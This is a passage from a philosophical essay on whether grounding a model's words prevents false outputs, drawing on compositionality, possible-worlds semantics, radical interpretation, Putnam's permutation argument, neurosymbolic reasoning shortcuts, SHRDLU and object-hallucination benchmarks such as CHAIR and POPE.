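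Fodor and Pylyshyn ask the reader to imagine learning English by memorising an enormous phrase book. A person could learn the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is independent. But any real speaker who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by the way sentences are built. If English allows a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase in that order, and if "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, then a speaker who knows "loves" can form four sentences, including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl".

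The words must also mean the same thing in each arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this the *principle of compositionality*: a word makes approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every expression in which it occurs. Idioms are exceptions, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean hardly helps someone understand "the man kicked the bucket". *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes Fodor and Pylyshyn's formula that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts "together with its constituent structure". "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same words with the same grounding, so a list of what each word stands for would not show which sentence somebody had said.

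A speaker limited to a phrase book of true sentences could not say anything false until the facts changed, but she could not say anything new either. Systematicity removes this protection, because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, even when she doesn't. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animal thought to be systematic too, and would be surprised to find an animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

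Philosophers still disagree about how far language models are compositional, and a survey by Millière (2026) lists this among the central points of dispute. The recombination argument does not depend on fully resolving this. Models write sentences that nobody has written before, and they can write "the girl loves John" as well as "John loves the girl". If the meanings of their words shifted from one sentence to the next, grounding each word once would achieve even less.

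Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a related contrast in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). Somebody has to explain the meanings of words to us, but we understand a new sentence without explanation because we understand its parts. We can understand the sentence without knowing whether it is true.

### Three people and four jobs

A small example shows how much correct grounding can leave undetermined. Ruth, Omar and Greta each have exactly one job, either nurse, physicist, baker or pilot, and they may share a job. A human or machine speaker has these seven words and can form sentences by putting "is a" between a name and a job.

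With three names and four jobs, the speaker can form 3 × 4 = 12 simple sentences, from "Ruth is a nurse" to "Greta is a pilot". Ruth, Omar and Greta each have one of the four jobs, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible worlds. In each world, exactly three of the twelve sentences are true, one for each person, and the other nine are false.

Now suppose that all seven words are perfectly grounded. "Ruth" refers to Ruth, "nurse" stands for the property of being a nurse, and so on. The words keep these meanings in all 64 worlds, so "nurse" still means nurse even in the world where all three people are bakers. The speaker therefore cannot work out from the grounding which world is the actual one. If it picks one of the twelve sentences at random, it has a 75% chance of being wrong, because nine of them are false. If it guesses all three jobs at once, it has a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all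 right.

We can also measure how much information the speaker lacks. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions are enough to find Ruth's job. The first could ask whether she is a nurse or physicist, rather than a baker or pilot, and the second could ask which of the remaining two she is. Finding all three people's jobs takes six questions, so if all 64 worlds are equally likely, the speaker lacks log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The table shows how learning different things would reduce the number of possible worlds.

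| What the speaker learns | Worlds left open | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| The meanings of all seven words | 64 | 0 |
| Ruth is not a nurse | 48 | about 0.4 |
| Ruth is a nurse | 16 | 2 |
| Ruth is a nurse and Omar is a physicist | 4 | 4 |
| The jobs of all three people | 1 | 6 |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) counted possibilities in the same way in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. Their example is a census that records only whether each of a community's three inhabitants is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant fits one of four descriptions, so there are again 64 complete descriptions of the community. They call the set of complete descriptions in which a sentence holds its *range*. The range of "the first inhabitant is a young man and the second is a young woman" contains four complete descriptions, just as four worlds remain open once the speaker knows Ruth's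 job and Omar's.

They also point out that information, as they define it, need not be true. "Ruth is a nurse" rules out 48 of the 64 worlds even if Ruth is in fact a pilot. A false sentence can therefore be as specific as a true one, which is partly why an invented birthday looks like an answer.

The 75% figure depends on there being four possible jobs. With more possible answers, a blind guess is wrong more often. A speaker who has to guess Kalai's birthday will name the wrong day about 364 times out of 365, however well grounded its words are.

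Language models don't guess blindly, because training text supplies many individual facts and regularities. For example, a speaker who knows that three quarters of the people in Ruth's town are nurses could answer "nurse" when asked about each resident's job and be wrong only about a quarter of the time. But that proportion is a fact about the town, and a speaker can understand the word "nurse" perfectly without knowing it.

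### Does grounding "nurse" settle who is a nurse?

The strongest objection to the example is that it assumes too weak a form of grounding. Grounding is supposed to connect a word to what it stands for in the world. If "nurse" stands for nurses, a perfect connection should link the word to every nurse, and to Ruth only if she is one. The speaker then could not be mistaken about whether Ruth is a nurse.

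The objection confuses a word's meaning with its *extension*, the set of things the word applies to. Carnap (1955) uses the example of "blue" in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*. The extension of "blue" is the class of all blue objects, while its *intension*, Carnap's term for the meaning, is the property of being blue. The extension depends on the facts, so painting a white door blue adds a member to the class of blue objects without changing what "blue" means.

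Two terms can also have the same extension but differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of "human" and "featherless biped", which apply to the same creatures but could have applied to different ones. It also discusses the phrase "the number of the planets". If this phrase meant the number itself, scientists could have found out how many planets there are by analysing language instead of having to observe the sky.

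The entry describes how Carnap made this distinction precise by treating the intension of a predicate as an assignment of an extension to every possible state of the world. In the example of the three jobs, the intension of "nurse" is a list of 64 lines, each giving the set of nurses in one possible world. One line covers the world where Ruth is a nurse and the others are bakers, and another covers the world where all three are pilots. A speaker who understands "nurse" perfectly has the whole list. To describe Ruth correctly, the speaker also needs to know which line describes the actual world, and the list does not indicate this.

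If grounding a word had to supply its extension, a speaker who had grounded "nurse" would know that Ruth is a nurse and that nobody else is. Omar and Greta could each still have any of the other three jobs, so 3 × 3 = 9 worlds would remain. If the speaker also knew the extensions of "physicist", "baker" and "pilot", only one world would remain, because the four extensions together contain exactly the six bits that were missing. Grounding in this sense would prevent false statements about who has which job, because the speaker would already have to know who has which job.

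People do not learn a word by learning everything it applies to. If grounding required this, nobody would understand "nurse", because nobody could list all the world's nurses, and the word's meaning would change whenever a hospital hired a new graduate. Disagreements would also be hard to describe. If one colleague thinks that Ruth is a nurse and another thinks she is a physicist, we would have to say that at least one of them has not grounded the word. Grounded words could never form a false statement, but only because anyone who made one would automatically count as having ungrounded words. The claim that grounding is sufficient to prevent false statements would then be true but useless to an engineer, who would have to collect all the facts before she could ground a single word.

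Grounding the name "Ruth" in the actual Ruth does fix its extension, since the word applies to her and to nobody else. But this only determines whom the sentence is about, so the sentence can still be wrong about her job.

A defender of Harnad might reply that his kind of grounding includes the ability to recognise a nurse, so a speaker could find out whether Ruth is one by observing her. This is an advantage, but the speaker can't rule out any of the 64 worlds until it looks, just as it would have to look behind the barn to know whether a zebra is there.

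The objection is right that the truth of a sentence depends on its words as well as on the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* illustrates this with a sentence about Anand and chess, which could have been false if Anand's relation to chess had been different, or if English speakers had used the word "chess" for tennis. Correct grounding protects a speaker against using "chess" for the wrong game, but not against being wrong about Anand.

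### Sentences that are true or false by meaning alone

The recombination argument has exceptions, because some sentences have the same truth value in every possible world. "Ruth is a nurse or Ruth is not a nurse" is true in all 64 worlds, and "Ruth is a nurse and Ruth is not a nurse" is false in all of them. Correct word meanings are enough to determine whether such sentences are true. Carnap, in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), calls a sentence *L-true*, or logically true, if its truth follows from the semantic rules of the language without reference to facts.

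The exceptions go beyond pure logic. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that whatever is a brown cow must be brown, because of what "brown" contributes to the phrase. Definitions give further cases, such as "bachelors are unmarried". Arithmetic also belongs here on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's account, which assigns no information at all to "17 × 19 = 323". (Philosophers since W. V. Quine have disputed whether there is a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The recombination argument needs only clear cases on the factual side, such as a person's job.)

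"Ruth is a nurse and a pilot" is false in all 64 worlds only because the example stipulates that everyone has one job. The meanings of "nurse" and "pilot" do not exclude each other, and a real nurse could also work as a pilot at weekends.

How common these exceptions are depends on how one counts them. If the speaker adds "not", "and" and "or" to its vocabulary, it can express any set of the 64 worlds, for example by listing the possibilities with "or" between them. If we identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true, the speaker can express 2⁶⁴ propositions, or about eighteen billion billion. All of these depend on the facts except two, one true in every world and one false in every world. By this measure the exceptions are negligible. But people often ask language models about mathematics, logic and definitions, so the exceptions make up a substantial part of what models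 are used for.

Some sentences about identity are a borderline case. "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for the same Roman, and *Intensional Logic* explains that on the usual view of names this makes "Cicero is Tully" a necessary truth. Once both names have their correct referents, the sentence is true regardless of any other facts about the world. Even so, a reader may have met "Cicero" in one book and "Tully" in another without realising they were the same man. She could use both names correctly and still sincerely say that Cicero was not Tully.

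### Having the truth and saying it

A system can contain everything that determines whether a sentence is true and still fail to produce the true sentence. In mathematics, the first obstacle is that the system must work out what its words and rules imply. Carnap and Bar-Hillel could assign no information to "17 × 19 = 323" because they had in mind an ideal receiver, a "superhuman fictitious intellect" with a perfect memory and knowledge of all logic and mathematics. They grant that the sentence could, in another sense, be quite informative to some people. A schoolchild who understands every numeral and knows what multiplication is may still write "17 × 19 = 313".

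A machine can produce false statements even when it already contains all the relevant facts. Suppose it stores a complete and correct list of the jobs of Ruth, Omar and Greta, but a separate part, with no connection to the list, produces sentences by drawing at random from the twelve possible pairings of person and job. The machine contains all six bits of information about their jobs, but 75% of its statements are still false.

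People can also say false things with words they understand. If Ruth falsely tells a stranger that she is a pilot, she understands her words and knows her own job. Mácha draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and the bullshitter, who wants to make an impression and does not care whether what he says is true. Mácha thinks a model's false outputs resemble bullshit because training rewards a fluent and fitting continuation, whether or not it is accurate. This describes pre-training better than post-training. He adds that a bullshitter could choose to tell the truth, whereas a model, in his view, has no notion of truth to disregard.

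Mácha considers the ability to represent truths necessary for avoiding hallucinations, but he accepts that a system could have it and still produce falsehoods. He treats supplying true propositions as a separate matter, since a model that could represent every possible fact would still need a reliable source to learn which ones were actual.

The example with three people makes it possible to state a rule that would prevent false statements altogether. Let *W*(*s*) be the set of worlds in which a sentence *s* is true, and let *K* be the set of worlds that the speaker's information leaves open. The speaker should assert *s* only if *s* is true in every world that is still open:

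assert *s* only if *K* ⊆ *W*(*s*)

As long as the speaker's information is correct, the actual world is in *K*, and nothing the speaker asserts under this rule can be false. Grounding supplies the sentence's truth condition, *W*(*s*). If a speaker has grounded words but no other information, *K* contains all 64 worlds, so the rule allows it to assert only sentences that are true by meaning alone, and none of these say what job anyone has. Once the speaker learns that Ruth is a nurse, *K* shrinks to 16 worlds and it may assert that she is one. It still may not assert "Omar is a physicist", because that is true in only four of those 16 worlds.

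## How much must a speaker get right for its words to have meaning?

In the example of Ruth, Omar and Greta, seven words were grounded before any sentence was checked for truth. That order makes sense only if words can get their meanings one at a time, regardless of what the speaker goes on to say with them. Several influential philosophers of language denied that they can. If those philosophers were right, a speaker must be right about a great deal for its words to have meaning, so grounding and truth are harder to separate than the recombination argument implies.

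### Why a state that refers must be able to be wrong

However closely meaning depends on truth, a theory of grounding has to allow for mistakes, and the simplest theories do not. Suppose that a mental state represents whatever regularly causes it. Horses regularly cause people to think "horse", but so do some cows on dark nights. We want to say that a person who sees such a cow and thinks "horse" is mistaken, but on this theory the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night", so it is correct. The same reasoning turns every regular mistake into the correct use of a broader concept. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem* because the theory adds an "or" to what the thought means. Fodor discussed it in *Psychosemantics* (1987).

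The same question arises for a pattern of activity that researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which David Chalmers (2025) mentions in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The pattern responds especially to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges can activate it too. The model may sometimes mistake another bridge for the Golden Gate, or the pattern may stand for a broader class of bridges. A list of the things that activate it cannot settle which is true. An online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, makes the same point about a network whose "horse" vector is sometimes active when it should not be. Statistics can show how often the vector and horses occur together, but not that the vector was wrong on a particular occasion.

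Fred Dretske proposed a solution in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). During a learning period, a teacher makes sure that the child's thought "horse" occurs only with horses. This fixes the thought's meaning, so if a cow triggers it later, the child has made a mistake. Fodor replied that a cow on a dark night would have triggered the thought during the lessons too, had one been there, so the lessons do not rule out the meaning "horse or cow on a dark night". He also saw no clear point at which learning ends. This second objection applies less to language models, because developers usually stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. But Dretske's solution requires a perfect match between a symbol and what it stands for during learning, and training text contains many falsehoods.

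Millikan and Neander, whose work Coelho Mollo and Millière build on, explain mistakes by appeal to functions. For example, a cell whose function is to detect edges makes a mistake when it fires and there is no edge. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see the sides of a triangle that nobody drew. Philosophers who explain mistakes this way can still disagree about which responses are mistakes. When a frog snaps at a pellet, Millikan would say it has mistaken the pellet for food, while Neander would say it has correctly detected something small, dark and moving.

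Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that anything that can represent can also misrepresent. A theory on which grounded states are never wrong would therefore fail as a theory of grounding, so nobody can use it to show that grounding prevents false outputs.

Theories based on functions also tolerate a lot of error. In Millikan's example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers of danger. Beavers startle easily, so most of the slaps may be false alarms. A slap still means danger because beavers kept the habit for the times when the danger was real. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that representations must generally be accurate enough, enough of the time, to be worth having. They allow similar exceptions, since an animal loses little by fleeing from ten harmless shadows but may die if it misses one predator.

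### Can a word have a meaning outside a sentence?

A different tradition starts with sentences. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege advised readers to consider what a word means only as part of a sentence, a rule known as the *context principle*. Frege was interested in number words. Someone who asks what "two" stands for by itself may picture two dots, which doesn't help with arithmetic. It is more useful to ask what "two" contributes to sentences such as "Jupiter has two more moons than we thought". In the *Tractatus*, as *Language Without Propositions* recounts, Wittgenstein similarly held that a name has meaning only in the context of a proposition.

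The context principle fits language models quite well, because training and post-training always use words in running text. It also counts against grounding a vocabulary item by item before the system produces any sentences. But it doesn't limit how much of what a speaker says can be false. "Ruth is a nurse" shows what "nurse" contributes to a sentence whether or not Ruth is one. Once the word has a meaning, a speaker can use it in new sentences, which is all that the recombination argument requires.

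W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), writing that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". His reason was that observations never test a sentence by itself, so no sentence has its own set of observations that would refute it. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted, they could have given up the theory. Instead, they assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they again proposed an unknown planet, but it did not exist and the theory had to change.

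*Holism* is the view that the meaning of a sentence depends on its place in a whole theory. If so, the meaning of a word does too, and the connection between "planet" and planets depends on what people believe about planets. An extreme version is hard to accept. If every belief affected the meaning of every word, two people who disagreed about whether Ruth is a nurse would mean different things by "nurse", and so would not be disagreeing. A moderate version requires only that speakers share enough beliefs about nurses, without specifying which ones.

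### Making sense of a stranger

Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that most of these shared beliefs must be true. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe what the speaker says and when, but what she says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, which is to assume that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings and use that assumption to work out what she means.

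Suppose an interpreter at a research hospital hears a stranger apply the word "tarn" to nine nurses and one physicist. Nine of the stranger's ten statements are true if "tarn" means "nurse", but only one is true if it means "physicist", so by the principle of charity the interpreter should translate it as "nurse". If the stranger had applied the word to nine physicists and one nurse, the interpreter would conclude that it meant "physicist", not that the stranger was bad at recognising nurses. With five of each, the interpreter would have no reason to prefer either translation.

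A translator can take charity too far. Translating the word as "nurse or that particular physicist" would make all ten statements true. This is the disjunction problem again. A translator who always chose the translation that made the most statements true would never find a speaker mistaken. Charity therefore has to allow for errors, especially ones that are easy to explain. For example, the speaker may have mistaken the physicist for a nurse because the physicist had borrowed a nurse's coat.

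Davidson thought an interpreter had no choice but to be charitable. *Language Without Propositions* quotes him as saying that agreement and disagreement are intelligible "only against a background of massive agreement". For example, two colleagues can disagree about whether Ruth is a nurse only if they agree about who Ruth is and roughly what nurses do. Davidson thought that if nobody could interpret a creature's beliefs as largely consistent and true, we would have no reason to count it as saying anything.

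DeepSeek-V3 gave three different false dates for Kalai's birthday, but each was the right kind of answer, a day in the calendar. If it had answered "purple" and "seven kilometres", we would have doubted that "birthday" in its output meant birthday at all.

David Lewis proposed another version of radical interpretation in 1974. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside his head, and must work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on. Lewis also understood charity differently. His interpreter should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs Karl ought to have given his evidence and history, whether or not they are true. If Karl grew up with an almanac full of misprints, a good interpretation will give him many false beliefs about tides.

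If Davidson is right, the recombination argument needs a qualification. Grounded words could still form a false sentence, but a speaker could not sincerely use them to say false things nearly every time, because with enough errors the words would no longer have the meanings that made the sentences false. Lewis's version allows more error when a speaker has misleading evidence. Neither version guarantees that any particular statement is true. A speaker could use meaningful words and be right about 950 of 1,000 matters, but the principle of charity would not help her identify the fifty statements she should withdraw.

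If, as the principle of charity implies, words have meaning only when the speaker is mostly right, an engineer cannot ground a model's words first and expect accuracy to follow. Grounding them would include making most of the model's statements true.

### Are language models right often enough?

Mácha and Chalmers disagree about whether language models meet this standard. Mácha argues that the models' false outputs are too pervasive and incoherent for an interpreter to find the background of agreement that Davidson requires. He concludes that there are strong grounds to doubt that radical interpretation can give them beliefs. He rejects the reply that people make mistakes too. He says a person's mistake is usually a failure within a system of beliefs she can use to justify her claims, whereas a language model produces true and false statements by the same statistical mechanism.

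Chalmers thinks that radical interpretation suits AI systems well, particularly in Lewis's version. Nobody has complete knowledge of Karl's brain, but developers can inspect nearly everything that happens inside a model. He accepts that models are unreliable, but points out that they give consistently correct answers on many issues, which suggests true beliefs. Where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it may have a false belief. Where its answers change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next, Chalmers suggests that it has no stable belief on the matter. (He uses "belief" loosely here, and says that those who object to giving beliefs to a machine can speak of its models of the world.)

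Chalmers has the better case on how often models are right. Current models answer most everyday questions correctly, and many of their errors concern details such as a little-known person's birthday. Researchers who study false outputs also look for questions that models get wrong, so their examples make falsehood seem more common than it is in ordinary use. Charity also applies to what a speaker believes, not to every sentence she utters. On Chalmers's account, DeepSeek-V3's three contradictory birthdays for Kalai show that it has no belief about the date, so they would not count as three false beliefs.

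Lewis's version would also excuse some of the stable errors. Mácha cites research on large text collections from before 2020, in which far more statements called Pluto the ninth planet than called it a dwarf planet. If a model trained on such text called Pluto a planet, it would believe what its evidence supported. Lewis's version would not excuse an invented birthday, because a system with no evidence about a date should have no opinion about it.

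These replies do not answer Mácha's point about justification, which concerns why a model is right, not how often. A recording of someone reading an encyclopedia aloud produces mostly true sentences, but nobody would attribute beliefs to the recording. A high rate of truth may be necessary for interpretation, but it is not sufficient. Every sentence might be true while the words refer to the wrong things, which is the opposite of the possibility that the recombination argument describes.

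### True sentences with the wrong referents

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the truth of all a speaker's sentences does not determine what her words refer to. Two people are enough to show how his *permutation argument* works. Suppose that Ruth is a nurse, Omar is a physicist, and Ruth taught Omar. An interpreter can read the speaker's words in the intended way or swap Ruth and Omar throughout:

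| Words | Intended reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruth" | Ruth | Omar |
| "Omar" | Omar | Ruth |
| "is a nurse" | applies to Ruth | applies to Omar |
| "is a physicist" | applies to Omar | applies to Ruth |
| "taught" | holds from Ruth to Omar | holds from Omar to Ruth |

On the swapped reading, "Ruth is a nurse" is about Omar, and it is true because "is a nurse" now applies to Omar. "Omar is a nurse" is about Ruth, and it is false on both readings. "Ruth taught Omar" is true on both. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "someone" also keep the same truth value on both readings, because the changes to the names and the other words always cancel out.

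It might seem that the two readings would come apart if the facts were different, for instance if Ruth retrained as a physicist. But the swapped reading can take this into account. Let "is a nurse" apply to each of the two people exactly when the *other* one is a nurse. More generally, let π be the swap, so that π(Ruth) is Omar and π(Omar) is Ruth. A name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and a word *F* now applies to π(*x*) in a possible world exactly when it used to apply to *x* in that world:

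new *F* applies to π(*x*) in *w* ⟺ old *F* applies to *x* in *w*

Every sentence then keeps its truth value in every possible world, so it also keeps its truth condition. For example, Putnam reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. The number of alternatives grows quickly, from 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign names among three people to more than 3.6 million among ten.

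The obvious reply is that "Ruth" refers to Ruth because people who met her passed the name on. Putnam answered that this explanation is just more sentences, and an interpreter can swap the referents of their words too, including "refers" and "met". His critics replied that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whatever anyone says about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can give the same reply, since their two conditions for reference concern a state's history and its actual links to the world. Lewis added that some properties are more natural candidates for meanings than others. Being a nurse is a better candidate than having a counterpart who is a nurse, and for the same reason "nurse" is a better translation of "tarn" than "nurse or that particular physicist".

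If the critics are right, reference involves more than true sentences. But a speaker whose words had the swapped references would say the same sentences as a speaker whose words had the intended ones, and the same number would be false. So counting errors cannot show whether a system's words refer to the right things.

### Right answers from confused concepts

This problem arises in practice in *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules. The network identifies which concepts apply to an image, and the rules then determine an answer. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), describe a driving program with the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Developers often train such a program only on the correct action for each image, because labelling every object is expensive. The program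 may then classify pedestrians as red lights. It still stops for them, so its answers are correct and training does not penalize the mistake.

Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the program gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but grounds its concepts wrongly. They prove that if the rules lead from two different combinations of concepts to the same answer, even an infinite number of correctly labelled answers may not reveal which combination the network should have recognised. For example, suppose a program that adds pictures of digits has seen only that a 2 and a 3 add up to 5, and that a 4 and a 5 add up to 9. It can get both sums right by reading the 2 as a 4, the 3 as a 1, the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6.

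Unlike Putnam's swap, a reasoning shortcut can be detected, because the rules keep their intended meaning while the concepts change. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato and colleagues had already analysed the program that classifies pedestrians as red lights. They explain that if engineers moved it to an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when people were in the road.

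Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this with computer-generated traffic scenes. Programs had to decide which actions were allowed, such as going forward or turning left. The researchers scored the actions and the concepts separately using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. DeepProbLog, a neurosymbolic system which they trained only on the correct actions, scored 0.80 for actions but 0.49 for concepts. When the researchers changed the rules to allow for emergencies, its score for actions fell to 0.62. In a separate task with sums of handwritten digits, it scored 0.94 for the sums and 0.06 for the digits.

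Among the other systems in the driving test, higher scores for concepts did not always come with higher scores for actions. One that used CLIP scored 0.43 for concepts, lower than DeepProbLog, but its score for actions fell only from 0.90 to 0.81 under the emergency rules. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers had to extract the system's concepts by a separate method that can add noise. The system with the best score for concepts, 0.61, had received labels for some of the objects, but it scored only 0.60 for actions, the lowest result for actions under the original rules. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its last layer, which was too simple to work out the right action from the concepts.

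Unlike language models and other ordinary neural networks, these systems have explicit rules, so researchers can specify which concepts the network should have learned. The results still show that correct answers are weak evidence of correct concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts are harmless if the only goal is accurate answers to the same kind of question. They cause trouble when someone reuses the concepts under new rules or asks for an explanation. For example, the explanation might be that the car stopped for a red light, even though the street had no traffic lights.

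A few labelled examples can sometimes teach a model the right concepts when thousands of correct answers do not. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave DeepProbLog one labelled picture of each digit and changed the network so that it classified new pictures by their similarity to labelled ones. Its accuracy at recognising digits rose from 8% to 97%. The same method helped much less with real street scenes, where 126 labelled dashcam images raised the F1 score for concepts only from 0.08 to 0.16.

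## Which false outputs does better grounding of words prevent?

Connecting symbols to the right things can remove many errors at once, as a few labelled pictures did for the digit-reading program. This is compatible with the recombination argument, because that argument concerns sentences whose words are already correctly grounded. How many false outputs better grounding would prevent therefore depends on how many come from poorly grounded words.

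### Four mistakes about one photograph

Suppose a model that accepts images has to describe a photograph of Ruth leading a grey horse past a fence. Its description could be wrong in at least four ways.

| What is wrong | Example | What a better link between word and thing could do |
|---|---|---|
| The thing | "Ruth is leading a cow" | Remove the error, if the link lets the model recognise horses |
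| The property | "The horse is brown" | Remove the error, if the model also assigns the colour to the right thing |
| The relation or order | "The horse is leading Ruth" | Little, because each word already fits something in the picture |
| A fact about something absent | "The horse was born in March" | Nothing directly, because the picture doesn't show a birthday |

A model can also mistake what a word refers to when no pictures are involved. Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. If a user asks about the researcher and a model replies that he won six championships with the Chicago Bulls, it has given a fact about the basketball player instead. Better linking the name to the right person in that conversation would prevent this error.

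The cause of a false output is not always clear. A model might call the horse brown because it confuses grey with brown, or because Ruth's coat is brown and the model has assigned that colour to the horse. Only the first is a fault in the grounding of a word.

### A zebra at first sight

Grounding can let a system check whether a claim is true, as Harnad's definition of a zebra as "horse & stripes" illustrates. Suppose a zoo visitor claims there is a zebra in the next enclosure, and a robot has detectors for horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. The robot can replace "zebra" with its definition, run both detectors on the enclosure and reject the claim if either finds nothing. A program with only a dictionary has the same definition but can't apply it to the enclosure.

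This is a considerable advantage, because a few detectors can check claims about many things. A system with a hundred detectors could test 4,950 different two-part definitions, most of them without ever being shown an example. Harnad's behavioural test also sets a high standard, since a system must be able to "discriminate, identify and describe" the objects and states of affairs its symbols refer to. A robot that regularly misdescribed what was in front of it would fail, so grounding in his sense includes considerable accuracy about visible things.

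However, a system learns the detectors from the confusable examples it has met so far, and Harnad says that this resolves the confusion only "provisionally". A robot that has learned to tell horses from cows and mules may still mistake a pony with painted stripes for a zebra.

The definition also leaves out where the stripes are. If a plain horse stands under a striped awning, both detectors respond correctly, and a robot that merely combines their results will report a zebra. The robot also needs to register that the stripes belong to the awning, which researchers call *binding*. A system can fail at binding even when it grounds "horse" and "stripes" perfectly.

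### What kept SHRDLU's descriptions true

SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, did very well at describing its surroundings with words that had no connection to anything outside a computer. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes how it discussed a table of toy blocks in typed English and moved them on request. The blocks and the robot that moved them existed only as a picture on a screen. SHRDLU had no camera. Winograd pretended that the robot had an eye and gave the program a list of every object's size, shape, colour and location. By Harnad's standard, "block" in SHRDLU was an ungrounded symbol linked to other symbols.

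SHRDLU's statements about the blocks were nevertheless true, because it checked the list before making them. When the user asked whether there was a large block behind a pyramid, the program searched for every object that fitted, found three and named them. To name an object, it took the colour and size from the list and counted the objects that fitted that description, writing "the green cube" only if there was just one.

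SHRDLU checked the user's statements in the same way. The user once typed that five blocks had earlier been to the left of the box, and SHRDLU replied that there had been only four and listed them. When the user asked why it had dropped a certain block, it answered that it could not explain "a non-existent event", because it had no record of doing so. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, it looked for an example, found none and said that it didn't know.

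The program could not check everything the user told it. He also said that he liked blocks that were not red but disliked anything that supported a pyramid. Winograd explains that SHRDLU had complete information about locations but accepted statements like these at face value. It used them to answer that the user liked two of the things in the box. If he had been lying about his tastes, that answer could have been false, even though the program would have used "like" and "box" in exactly the same way.

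SHRDLU could do something similar to recognising a zebra. The user defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program used the definition to look for steeples on the table. It found none and built one when asked.

Checking worked so well because the list was SHRDLU's whole world, so nothing could change on the table without changing in the list. A real robot would need something like Harnad's detectors to keep its list up to date. Grounding through the detectors would make the entries reliable, and checking by search would make sure that each sentence agreed with them. Without the search, SHRDLU could have used the same vocabulary to call a red cube green in a grammatical sentence.

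### Objects that are not in the picture

Today's vision-language models typically divide an image into small squares called patches, turn each patch into a vector, and process these vectors together with the word vectors. This gives them a link between words and visible things that text-only models lack, and researchers have tested for years how far this link keeps the models' descriptions true.

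The early tests concerned objects. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced a measure called CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with those in the image. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences that mention an absent object / all sentences

For example, a caption for Ruth's photograph that mentions a horse, a fence and a dog has a CHAIRᵢ of 1/3, because one of the three objects is not in the photograph. CHAIRₛ counts the whole sentence as faulty. The researchers combined object labels with captions written by people to determine what a photograph contains. With only one of these sources, the measure counted real objects as invented when that source left them out.

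They also found that captioning systems which invented more objects tended to make errors that fit common patterns in language. A system trained on thousands of captions about people at desks may add a keyboard to a desk without one. Even if the system connects the word "keyboard" to keyboards well, the patterns it learned from text can outweigh what the picture shows.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In 2023, the model LLaVA mentioned an absent object in about 33% of its captions when researchers asked for a short caption, and in about 63% when they asked for a brief description. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) therefore introduced a test called POPE, which replaces captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?".

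Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are absent from the image. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), these objects are chosen at random, because they are common in the whole collection, or because they often appear with the objects in the picture, a method called adversarial. For a photograph of a dining table without chairs, an adversarial question would be about a chair. With six questions for each of 500 images, three ways of choosing absent objects and three collections of images, the full test has 27,000 questions.

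Some of the models in the original test answered "yes" nearly every time, so they got only about half the answers right. InstructBLIP, the most accurate, got about 89% right when the absent objects were chosen at random but under 75% when they were adversarial. Since it usually answered correctly about randomly chosen absent objects, its main difficulty was with absent objects that were likely guesses.

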